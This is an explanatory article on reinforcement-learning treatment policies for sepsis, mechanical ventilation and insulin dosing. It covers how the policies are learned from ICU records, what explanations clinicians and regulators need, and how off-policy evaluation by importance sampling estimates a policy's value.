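# Explaining treatment policies learned by reinforcement learning: what clinicians and regulators need

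## How a treatment policy is learned from patient records

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results appear later. Researchers apply it to hospital records to learn a treatment policy, which is a rule that takes a description of a patient and gives an action, such as a dose, or a probability for each possible action. They have learned such policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and drug dosing. Clinicians who might follow a policy and regulators who might approve it will want reasons for its recommendations, and the reasons available depend on how the policy is learned.

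A hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old man who weighs 70 kg, is in intensive care with pneumonia that has turned into sepsis. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure due to infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to the current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). The man's blood pressure is low because he has too little circulating fluid and his blood vessels have widened. His doctors can give him intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the vessels and raise the pressure.

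The doctors have fairly definite advice for the first hours. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram within three hours (2.1 litres for this man), then vasopressors if his blood pressure stays low, with an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure. If a patient's organs still lack blood after that, the guidelines suggest either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rate the evidence as low in certainty. The doctors therefore check new measurements and choose again at intervals, perhaps every four hours. Learned sepsis policies address this stage of treatment.

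### From a record to a decision process

Treatment policies are learned from records that intensive care units keep routinely. Much of this work uses two American research databases. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) contains records of 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022, though many studies still use the previous version, MIMIC-III. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) covers 200,859 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Both include vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, but gaps in the records limit what anyone can learn from them. For example, only 152 of the 208 eICU hospitals have any drug infusions on record. eICU gives the patient's status on leaving hospital, whereas MIMIC-IV includes deaths up to a year after discharge.

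Researchers model each stay as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions in a changing situation. The *state*, s, is the summary of the patient that the policy uses to choose an action. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used 48 numbers for each four-hour window, including age, heart rate, lactate and fluid output. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is doubtful when the state is a snapshot of the patient, since two patients with the same blood pressure may have reached it in very different ways. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, therefore treated the patient's true condition as hidden and trained a neural network to compress the whole history of measurements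 and doses into the state.

The *action*, a, is what the clinicians gave during the step. Sun and Tang sorted fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions. The fluid levels over four hours are none, less than 500 mL, 500 mL to 1 litre, 1 to 2 litres, and 2 litres or more. The *transition* probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that a patient in state s who receives action a will next be in state s′. These probabilities are unknown, and the records contain only examples of transitions.

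The *reward*, r, is a score for how things turn out, and people have to choose it. Sun and Tang gave 100 points at the final step if the patient survived and zero otherwise. Raghu and colleagues gave 15 points for survival, took away 15 for death, and added small amounts along the way for changes in an organ-failure score and in lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. These choices reflect medical opinions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that a reward based only on blood pressure could lead to harmful overdosing of vasopressors, because high doses are the quickest way to earn that reward.

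Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a factor called the *discount*, γ, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and four-hour steps, survival credited 80 hours ahead is twenty steps away and keeps 82% of its weight. With one-hour steps, it is eighty steps away and keeps only 45%. The length of the step therefore matters, but the usual choice of four hours is mostly habit. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), cut their records into four-hour windows, and Sun and Tang found that nearly every later sepsis study did the same. When Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on past patients, the policies that performed best and most consistently overall used one-hour or two-hour steps.

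### The value of a dose

A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* in a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward expected from that state onward under the policy. A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the same expectation with the first action fixed: give dose a now and follow the policy afterwards. The Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

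Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, weighted by their transition probabilities. The value of a dose is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the patient's next state, assuming every later choice is the best one available. Q* also determines the policy, which is to choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

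Suppose that survival earns 100 points, death costs 100, and nothing in between earns or costs anything. One option for the man with pneumonia is to raise his norepinephrine and hold back on fluid. By the policy's estimates this leads with probability 0.7 to a state worth 60 and with probability 0.3 to a state worth −20. Its Q-value is

0.99 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−20)) = 0.99 × (42 − 6) = 35.64.

The alternative, another litre of fluid with the norepinephrine unchanged, has a Q-value of 31, so the policy recommends the norepinephrine. If we ignore the discount, a value of 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of survival and −20 to a 40% chance. The gap of 4.64 points between the two options is therefore a little over two percentage points of estimated survival.

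The policy's choice rests only on the difference between 35.64 and 31. A doctor who made the same choice might say that the man's lungs already sound wet and that more fluid would make them worse. Physiology did shape the numbers, through the patients in the records, but the comparison itself contains nothing about lungs. Any explanation that mentions lungs has to come from a separate method, and someone then has to check whether it describes what actually produced the output, a property researchers call faithfulness.

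(Only the gap matters, and the level can mislead. A Q-value may be high because the patient is nearly ready to go home, whatever dose he gets. Raghu and colleagues built their network to estimate the two parts separately: how good the patient's state is, and how much the particular action adds.)

The 60 and the −20 come from the same equation, applied one step later. In Q-learning, the method that Raghu and colleagues used, a neural network's estimates start out arbitrary. The training program then goes through the recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. At each step, it compares the network's Q(s, a) with r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. Where survival is the only reward, it is recorded at the last step of a stay, so the first passes through the data correct little besides the estimates for that step.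 Further passes extend the corrections backward, step by step, to the doses given several days before.

### Learning without trying

Treatment policies are learned from existing patient records because a program can't safely try out doses on septic patients the way it can try out moves in a game. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as learning from previously collected data with no further data collection.

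Researchers then distinguish two policies. The *behaviour policy* is the way clinicians in the records actually chose treatments. No hospital wrote it down as a rule, so researchers estimate it. For each moment in a patient's stay, Sun and Tang found the most similar moments in other stays and counted which doses those patients received. The *target policy* is the learned one. No patient has ever been treated under it, so researchers have to estimate its value from patients treated under the behaviour policy, giving more weight to those whose treatment happened to resemble what the target policy would have chosen.

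A characteristic error of offline learning is to overestimate the value of treatments that the records don't cover. Suppose that no patient like this man ever received two litres of fluid together with the top dose of norepinephrine. The network still produces a Q-value for that combination, and if the value is too high, the records contain no outcomes to correct it. Because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions, it tends to select these overestimates. The usual remedy is to exclude actions that were rarely or never taken in similar patients. Sun and Tang's algorithm ignores any action whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold.

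Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the 2018 sepsis policy, took a similar precaution. In their 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they reported that in 513 of the model's 750 patient states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. They offered this as a sign of safety, and to some extent it is one. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

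### Why this is harder than predicting risk

Hospitals already use software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes the step from such software to treatment policies as a move from "what will happen" to "what should be done". If a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of death, we can check the prediction by seeing whether about 200 die. There is no comparable check on a recommended dose, because the record shows what a patient received and whether he lived, but not what would have happened on a different dose. The medical literature also has no settled account of what good treatment would have been, which is partly why Raghu and colleagues chose reinforcement learning.

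Each decision also affects later ones. A litre of fluid given at noon changes the patient's lungs and blood pressure at four o'clock, and therefore which treatments are sensible then. With 25 actions at each of twenty steps, there are more than 10^27 possible courses of treatment, but Raghu and colleagues had only 17,898 patients. The Markov assumption makes the problem manageable because it lets patients who reached a similar state by different routes count as evidence about the same choice. How much this helps depends on how well the state is described.

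Komorowski and colleagues used survival at 90 days as their reward, arguing that this is what matters to patients and that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation in the short run can end in worse survival. The argument is medically sound, but the delay makes learning harder, because the algorithm has to estimate how much each dose in the stay contributed to a single outcome recorded weeks after the last dose. The delay also makes the recommendations hard to check at the bedside, since a doctor can see within the hour whether norepinephrine has raised the patient's blood pressure, but not whether it has raised the chance of being alive in three months.

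### Three things to explain

"Why does it recommend more norepinephrine?" can be a request for quite different information, depending on who is asking.

The doctor at the bedside mostly wants a *recommendation explanation*, which gives the reasons for recommending this dose for this patient now. She has to decide within minutes whether to follow the recommendation, and she knows things about the patient that the software may not have. It would help her to know which measurements most affected the estimate and how close the alternative dose came. The patient or his family may ask about the same dose, but the reward is likely to matter more to them than the measurements. Prescott and colleagues note that many survivors of sepsis are left with new physical, cognitive or mental health problems. If a policy is trained on survival alone, all survivors count as equal successes, and a patient who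 would not accept certain outcomes has good reason to want to know that.

A hospital considering the software needs a *policy explanation*, a description of what the policy does across all the patients it might be used for, such as when it starts vasopressors and where it departs from local practice. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* gives a small example of how such an explanation can be used. Its developers presented a strategy for treating low blood pressure in a form that clinicians could inspect. The clinicians' comments led them to add variables and to concentrate on patients with a mean arterial pressure under 65 mm Hg. However, a description of the whole policy does not explain its individual recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues ranked the measurements that best predicted when their policy would give each drug, and when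 critics objected, they agreed that the ranking did not explain the advice for any single patient.

A regulator deciding whether the software may be sold will ask above all for an *evidence explanation*, an account of why anyone believes that patients do better under the policy. Hospitals need one too, as does any doctor who will defer to the software. Gottesman and colleagues suggest asking whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced the clinicians' decisions, and how many past patients are relevant to the estimate. Medical guidelines already include this kind of account. Each graded recommendation in the sepsis guideline is labelled strong or conditional and has a rating for the certainty of its evidence, whereas a Q-value of 35.64 has neither. According to Prescott and colleagues, a conditional recommendation means that a substantial minority of patients would not want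 the treatment, doctors should consider deciding jointly with the patient, and policy makers should hesitate to use it as a performance measure.

An explanation can accurately report why the software recommended a treatment without revealing that the learned values are wrong. Gottesman and colleagues describe how very sick patients may receive fluids earlier than others and still die more often, because they were sicker to begin with. If the state leaves out what made them sicker, the learned Q-values for fluid will be too low. The software could then accurately report that it recommended norepinephrine because norepinephrine had a Q-value of 35.64 and fluid had 31, and a chart of the whole policy would show fluid being given sparingly, in a consistent and medically plausible pattern. Someone would find the mistake only by checking how the value for fluid was learned.

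## Learned policies in sepsis, ventilation and drug dosing

Treatment policies learned from hospital records vary widely in the scope of the decisions they cover. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, recommends doses of two treatments at once for patients with sepsis. Later groups reused much of its method for a single drug, for ventilator settings and for insulin. Each policy's recommendations depend considerably on the choice of reward.

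### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues built their policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. For each patient they took up to 72 hours of records from around the onset of sepsis, with 48 variables for each four-hour step. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states, and two more states stood for death and discharge.

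The resulting policy is a lookup table. For the man with pneumonia, the software would find the group whose average measurements are closest to his and read off the action listed for it. Any differences between him and the other patients in that group don't affect the advice.

The actions form a five-by-five grid of fluid and vasopressor levels, as in Sun and Tang, but the cut-offs divide the recorded non-zero doses into quarters. The top fluid level starts at 530 mL over four hours, so 600 mL and two litres count as the same action. The top vasopressor level starts at 0.45 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, or about 32 micrograms a minute for a 70 kg man.

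With so few states, the researchers could estimate the transition probabilities by counting. If clinicians gave a particular dose 200 times in one state, and the patient moved next to a particular second state 30 of those times, the estimated probability of that transition is 15%. To guard against rarely tried treatments, they left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Survival to 90 days earned 100 points and death lost 100. An algorithm called policy iteration then started from a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, and switched each state to its best action. It repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing.

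Komorowski and colleagues first excluded patients who had been on vasopressors, had come off them by the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours of that point. Doctors may stop vasopressors when they judge that treatment has become futile, and the patient dies soon afterwards. The algorithm would have treated these decisions as attempts to keep the patient alive.

The researchers built 500 versions of the policy from different random samples of the Boston data and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. On the separate test data, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for this policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment, on a scale from −100 to 100. The reliability of this difference depends on the estimation method.

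Overall, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients received. Patients in the test data were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. When clinicians gave a different vasopressor dose from the one recommended, theirs was lower in three cases out of four. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened in either direction.

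The paper also describes the policy's decisions as "individualized and clinically interpretable". It bases this on the ranking of measurements mentioned earlier, which came from a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Doctors would consider most of the top-ranked measurements sensible. This is a fairly weak kind of interpretability, because a ranking can show that lactate matters without showing whether a high lactate counts for or against more fluid. The random forest is also a surrogate, a simpler or more convenient model trained to imitate the policy, so the ranking describes the policy only as well as the random forest imitates it.

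I don't think the lookup table is a full explanation either, though it is easier to inspect than a neural network. A hospital with the data could look up how many past patients had been in the same state as a given patient, what treatment they received and how many died. But the state is an average over dozens of measurements and has no clinical name, so a doctor would still have to work out what those patients had in common.

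### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addresses a much smaller decision. Each hour, for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the policy either starts vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure, or waits. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine isn't working well enough, but no randomised trial has settled at what dose of norepinephrine to do so.

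The study included 14,453 patients. The researchers learned the policy from 3,608 of them, at five hospitals in California, and evaluated it mainly on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. The state combined fixed facts, such as age and other illnesses, with 14 measurements that changed from hour to hour, for up to 120 hours. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose. The main article describes the result as a reinforcement learning model, and the details of the algorithm are in a supplement.

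In the 10,217 patients, the policy recommended vasopressin for 87%, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. The policy also recommended starting it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. For a 70 kg man, that means adding vasopressin at about 14 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute instead of 26. The timing differed less, with a median start of four hours after the onset of shock under the policy and five in practice.

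When care agreed with the policy, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when it did not (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is an association in past records, and it was sensitive to how the researchers set up the problem. It lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also evaluated three fixed rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. Following any of them was associated with higher odds of death than the clinicians' usual practice. The comparison is useful because a fixed rule needs hardly any explanation, so there would be little reason to use a learned policy if a fixed rule did equally well. It has the same weakness as the main result, though, because nobody assigned patients to the rules.

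A policy for a single decision is much easier to summarize than one for a full course of treatment. A patient followed for 120 hours can start vasopressin in any one of those hours or not at all, which makes 121 possible courses, while the AI Clinician has vastly more to choose from. OVISS can be summarized in one sentence as giving vasopressin to most of these patients and starting it when the norepinephrine dose is roughly half what is now usual. A summary of that length could convey only the general tendency of the AI Clinician.

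This also makes the policy easier to review, because a specialist can compare its advice with what doctors already know about vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues make this comparison, citing an earlier randomised trial in which patients with less severe shock seemed to do better on the drug, although the evidence for a difference between subgroups was weak (P = 0.10). They also report that the four factors with the most influence on the policy were the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, all of which an intensive-care doctor would recognise as relevant.

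Finally, a conventional two-group trial can test a single decision. A pilot in Cleveland randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin, which tests the idea behind OVISS but not the model. If the patients who start early do better, that will support earlier vasopressin in general, but it won't show that the model picks the right hour for each patient or the right patients to leave out. Because the policy recommends the drug to 87% of patients, most of any benefit may well come from simply starting earlier. If so, hospitals could adopt earlier vasopressin as an ordinary guideline, without the software.

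Because the question is narrow, the policy also gives no vasopressin dose and no advice on when to stop the drug. It doesn't account for the source of the infection or when surgeons dealt with it, because the records didn't capture either. It also doesn't cover whether the man with pneumonia needs another litre of fluid, and fluid was half of what the AI Clinician was designed to recommend.

### Ventilator settings

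A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. Among other things, doctors set the size of each breath (the tidal volume), the percentage of oxygen in the air, and the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths (PEEP), which keeps the air sacs from collapsing. Breaths that are too large or too forceful injure the lungs, and so does too much oxygen. Settings that are too low leave the patient short of oxygen or unable to clear carbon dioxide.

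In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) applied the AI Clinician's method to these three settings. Their system, VentAI, used 11,943 episodes of ventilation from MIMIC-III, with 44 measurements every four hours for up to 72 hours. Clustering produced 650 states, and seven levels for each setting gave 343 possible actions. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers used Q-learning to find the policy and estimated its value at 83.3, against 51.1 for clinicians. On 25,086 episodes from eICU, the estimate was 84.1. The article also gives 91.98 for the best policy on the Boston test patients, so even the size of the estimated gain varies within it.

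VentAI chose breaths of 5 to 7.5 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight (350 to 525 mL for an ideal weight of 70 kg) about three times as often as clinicians did. It chose oxygen levels above 55% about 60% less often, and moderate PEEP more often. Much of this was already recommended practice. Guidelines for patients with severe lung injury suggest starting at about 6 mL per kilogram, but the records date from 2001 to 2012, before many hospitals had adopted this. Peine and colleagues point out that doctors today would probably be closer to VentAI. It is reassuring that the policy arrived at a practice that trials support, but a hospital that already follows the guidelines would have less to gain from it.

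VentAI also recommended changing the settings more often than clinicians did. The article illustrates this with two men who both died within 90 days. Clinicians changed one man's settings five times in three days, and VentAI would have changed them 25 times. The researchers give each man's actual care a reward of −100 and VentAI's choices rewards of +96 and +98, which are the model's own estimates. Nobody can know whether either man would have lived with VentAI's choices, and a doctor who saw only the rewards side by side could easily mistake an estimate for an outcome.

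Survival is also a crude measure of how well someone set a ventilator, since a patient can survive with damaged lungs. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore supplement the reward for survival at 90 days (+1, or −1 for death) with smaller rewards every two hours for improvements in a severity score and in driving pressure, the pressure that stretches the lungs with each breath. Their policy, T-CQL, chooses five settings at once, from 13,440 combinations. They had records of 11,585 patients, so clinicians must have tried many of these combinations rarely or never.

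To deal with this, the researchers used a version of conservative Q-learning, a method that discourages high values for actions missing from the data. During training it adds a penalty for each recorded state:

penalty = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) − Q(s, a_recorded)

Here a_recorded is the action the clinician took, and the sum runs over all possible actions. The logarithmic term is close to the highest Q-value of any action, and τ controls how close. Suppose the network gives 60 points to a combination of settings nobody has tried and 35 to the one the clinician used, with every other combination well below these. With τ at 1, the penalty is almost exactly 25, and training pushes the two values towards each other. If the clinician's settings already have the highest value by a clear margin, the penalty is close to zero. Yu and colleagues multiply the penalty by a factor that grows in states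 where the network's estimates are less certain. They also feed the network a sequence of past states instead of a single snapshot.

On past records, T-CQL had an estimated value of 0.87, compared with 0.46 for clinicians. The researchers then ran the policies on 98 "digital twins", computer simulations of the heart and lungs calibrated with data from patients at a hospital in Aachen. T-CQL kept oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure within safe limits 47.96% of the time, compared with 43.88% for the clinicians' policy, a difference equivalent to four of the 98 twins.

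| Policy | Estimated value from past records | Safe limits met on digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.88% |
| BCQ (offline learning that stays close to recorded actions) | 0.63 | 41.83% |
| DeepVent (standard conservative Q-learning) | 0.79 | 34.69% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47.96% |

DeepVent, an earlier ventilation policy, had a much higher estimated value than the clinicians on past records but did clearly worse than them on the twins. The two tests measure different things, since a simulated lung can show a dangerous pressure but not whether the patient is alive after 90 days. Even so, a hospital that used estimated value to choose between DeepVent and its own doctors would have chosen DeepVent, which broke the safety limits more often in simulation.

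Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, question the use of a grid of settings. Dividing every setting into levels makes the number of combinations grow exponentially with the number of settings, and they argue that it also creates mismatches with the recorded treatments that can compromise safety. They adapted two offline algorithms to handle continuous and discrete settings together. Their reward combines ventilator-free days with physiological targets. Researchers have thus trained ventilation policies on at least three different definitions of success, and what a recommendation to raise the pressure means depends on which definition was used.

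In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) built a simulator from records in MIMIC-IV and eICU. Given a patient's state and a ventilator setting, it finds similar past patients who received that setting and estimates the probabilities of the next state from what happened to them. They compared seven offline algorithms and five versions of the reward. Double DQN, a variant of deep Q-learning, was among the algorithms that met guidelines for taking patients off the ventilator better than doctors' recorded practice did.

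Yu and colleagues had tried an algorithm of the same type on their digital twins, and it came last, keeping within the safe limits only 22.45% of the time. The studies had different goals, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they do show that good performance in simulation is weak evidence unless the simulator and the goal are specified. A simulator made from past records can reproduce whatever is misleading in those records, while one made from equations is limited to the physiology its designers included.

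### Insulin and other drugs

Insulin dosing is in some ways an easier problem than sepsis. A dose affects blood glucose within hours, staff measure glucose several times a day, and there is broad agreement on what levels are safe. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a policy called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. They divided each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime. The state summarises a patient's past glucose readings, diagnoses, test results and medication, together with symptoms that a language model extracted from doctors' notes.

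RL-DITR has two parts, a patient model and a policy. The patient model learns from the records to predict how glucose will respond to a dose. The policy then learns by trying doses on the patient model, with rewards based on the predicted glucose control. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate the doses physicians had prescribed, to keep its recommendations within a reasonable range.

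The patient model was imprecise. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test data, and the target range is only 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. However, the policy's doses differed from the physicians' by an average of only 1.1 units, so it mostly reproduced their existing practice. In a separate comparison on 40 patients, an expert panel set reference doses. The policy's doses differed from these by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians.

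Wang and colleagues then tried RL-DITR on 16 patients for five days. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. Time in the target range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last. Physicians reviewed the recommendations and adopted 90.2% of them. The trial had no control group. Hospital staff were adjusting the patients' insulin and monitoring them closely, so the patients' glucose might well have improved under ordinary care too. The trial shows that doctors can use the system for a few days without obvious harm, but it was too small to show much more.

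A larger trial from the same Shanghai hospital did not test RL-DITR, though it is easy to mistake for one that did. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomised 149 patients at three hospitals to insulin doses from a software system or from senior physicians. Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the physician group. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, which met the trial's standard for being no worse than the physicians. Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations.

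That system does not appear to use reinforcement learning. For its development, Ying and colleagues cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), where the best model was XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees to predict a known answer, in this case an insulin dose. It has no reward and doesn't weigh the later consequences of a dose. The strongest trial evidence among these insulin studies therefore can't count as evidence for learned treatment policies. It does suggest that software can match senior physicians at this task without reinforcement learning, so RL-DITR would have to do better than that to justify its greater complexity. A 2026 review of randomised trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*,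 similarly warns that "AI-assisted" covers a range of computational approaches.

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, studied a shorter and more volatile period, the first day after heart surgery. Their policy, GLUCOSE, recommends between 0 and 10 units of insulin each hour. They developed it on 6,148 MIMIC-IV patients, keeping 920 of them for testing, and then evaluated it on 649 eICU patients. The state contains more than 70 features, including the last four hours of glucose readings.

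Their unusually explicit reward gives 0.2 points for a glucose level between 140 and 180 mg/dL (7.8 to 10.0 mmol/L). Below 140 the score falls in a straight line to −1 at 70, and above 180 it falls to −1 at 220. The researchers also subtract 0.001 times the square of the dose, so a 10-unit dose lowers the score by 0.1 points and a 2-unit dose by 0.004. The discount is 0.67 per hour, compared with 0.99 per four-hour step for the AI Clinician, which gives the policy a planning horizon of only about three hours.

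Under this reward, a glucose level of 110 mg/dL scores −0.31, the same as a level of 197, which a doctor might not expect. When Desman and colleagues report how well patients did, they count anything from 70 to 180 as good control, which includes 110 but not 197. The reward has a medical basis, since guidelines for critically ill patients recommend 140 to 180 and low glucose can quickly be dangerous. But it also explains much of how the policy differs from clinicians. The largest disagreements occurred at levels near 140. In those cases, clinicians in the internal test data gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin and the policy recommended 1.8. A level of 140 is already at the bottom of the best-scoring range, so more insulin would probably lower the score. The researchers also ranked the features that most influenced the policy, and recent glucose was predictably important, but the reward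 better explains why the policy recommended so little insulin.

GLUCOSE also uses conservative Q-learning, but it estimates the whole range of possible results for each dose, not just the average. This is meant to help with rare but serious events such as a sharp drop in glucose. In the Boston test patients, the estimated value was 0.0 for the policy and −1.29 for clinicians. In the eICU patients, who came from other hospitals, the values were −0.63 and −1.02 respectively, so less than a third of the policy's advantage remained.

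The researchers also asked two senior endocrinologists to write ideal doses for 20 past patients, using the full day's records. The policy's doses were closer to these than the treating clinicians' doses were, with an average error of 0.9 units against 1.97 in the Boston patients and 1.90 against 2.24 in the others. The comparison was demanding for both the policy and the clinicians, because the endocrinologists could see how each patient's glucose had turned out.

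Work on other drugs is at an earlier stage. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) focused mainly on method in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that make the kidneys remove more fluid, for patients with sudden breathlessness. They argue that because the field has no standard procedure, earlier studies often used approaches that can fit policies too closely to their own data and evaluate them inaccurately. They propose a pipeline meant to produce more robust policies and disrupt the clinical workflow as little as possible. Their study is a simulation on past records from a single centre.

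### Tests on patients

The designs and the most advanced test in each of the main studies were as follows.

| Policy | Source | What it decides | Time step | What the reward measures | Most advanced test in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Komorowski and colleagues | Fluid and vasopressor doses | 4 hours | Survival | Past records |
| OVISS | Kalimouttou and colleagues | Whether to start vasopressin | 1 hour | Survival, blood pressure, lactate, organ failure, norepinephrine dose | Past records |
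| VentAI | Peine and colleagues | Three ventilator settings | 4 hours | Survival | Past records |
| T-CQL | Yu and colleagues | Five ventilator settings | 2 hours | Survival, severity of illness, driving pressure | 98 simulated patients |
| RL-DITR | Wang and colleagues | Insulin dose | Seven periods a day | Glucose control | 16 patients, no control group |
| GLUCOSE | Desman and colleagues | Hourly insulin after heart surgery | 1 hour | Glucose level, with a small cost for large doses | Past records, with specialists' ratings |

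Of the systems in these studies, only RL-DITR guided the treatment of actual patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the AI Clinician would need prospective evaluation, with real-time data and in clinical trials. Peine and colleagues called for VentAI to be compared with a control group. According to Yu and colleagues, a 2024 systematic review found that every reinforcement learning system for critically ill patients still relied on past records for evaluation. Yu and colleagues describe this as a significant obstacle to using such systems for ventilation.

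Some problems will only come up at the bedside. In the data behind the AI Clinician, each laboratory result is recorded at the time a nurse drew the blood, not when the laboratory reported the result. The policy therefore had access to some values before the doctors did. In live use, it would have to wait for those values or make a recommendation without them. A silent deployment, in which the software runs on live data but nobody acts on its output, can help find such problems safely. Desman and colleagues propose this as the next step for GLUCOSE, followed by a prospective trial.

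## Estimating a policy's value from past patients

If we ignore the discount, the AI Clinician's estimated value of 84.5 corresponds to about 8% of patients dying, and the estimated value of 56.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment corresponds to about 22%. Doctors chose the treatment for all of these patients, so Komorowski and colleagues had to infer the figure for the AI Clinician. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and most claims that a learned treatment policy does better than clinicians depend on it.

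### Reweighting past patients

Many of these estimates use importance sampling to weight past patients by how well their treatment fits the target policy. Researchers first estimate the behaviour policy, written b(a | s). For each decision in a patient's stay, they divide the target policy's probability for the recorded dose by the clinicians' probability for it. They then multiply these ratios along the whole stay to get the patient's weight:

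wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose the man with pneumonia received three doses. The target policy would have chosen them with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and clinicians with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The ratios are 1.6, 1.5 and 2, and multiplying them gives his weight, 4.8. His course of treatment would be 4.8 times as common under the target policy as it was in the records, so he counts as 4.8 patients.

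The last step is to average the outcomes. If Gᵢ is the total discounted reward of patient i and there are n patients, the two usual ways of averaging are

ordinary importance sampling: V = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

weighted importance sampling: V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the man survives, for 100 points, and the data contain three other patients. One died and has a weight of 0.9. The other two survived and have weights of 0.3 and 0. The weighted outcomes add up to 480 − 90 + 30 + 0 = 420. Ordinary importance sampling divides this sum by the number of patients, 4, and gives 105, which is more than the average of 100 if everyone lived. Weighted importance sampling divides it by the total weight, 6, and gives 70.

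Ordinary importance sampling is correct on average if the behaviour policy is known, but its variance can easily grow exponentially with the number of decisions (Jiang and Li, 2015, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) saw this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, where their unweighted estimates for a sepsis policy learned from MIMIC-III lay many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

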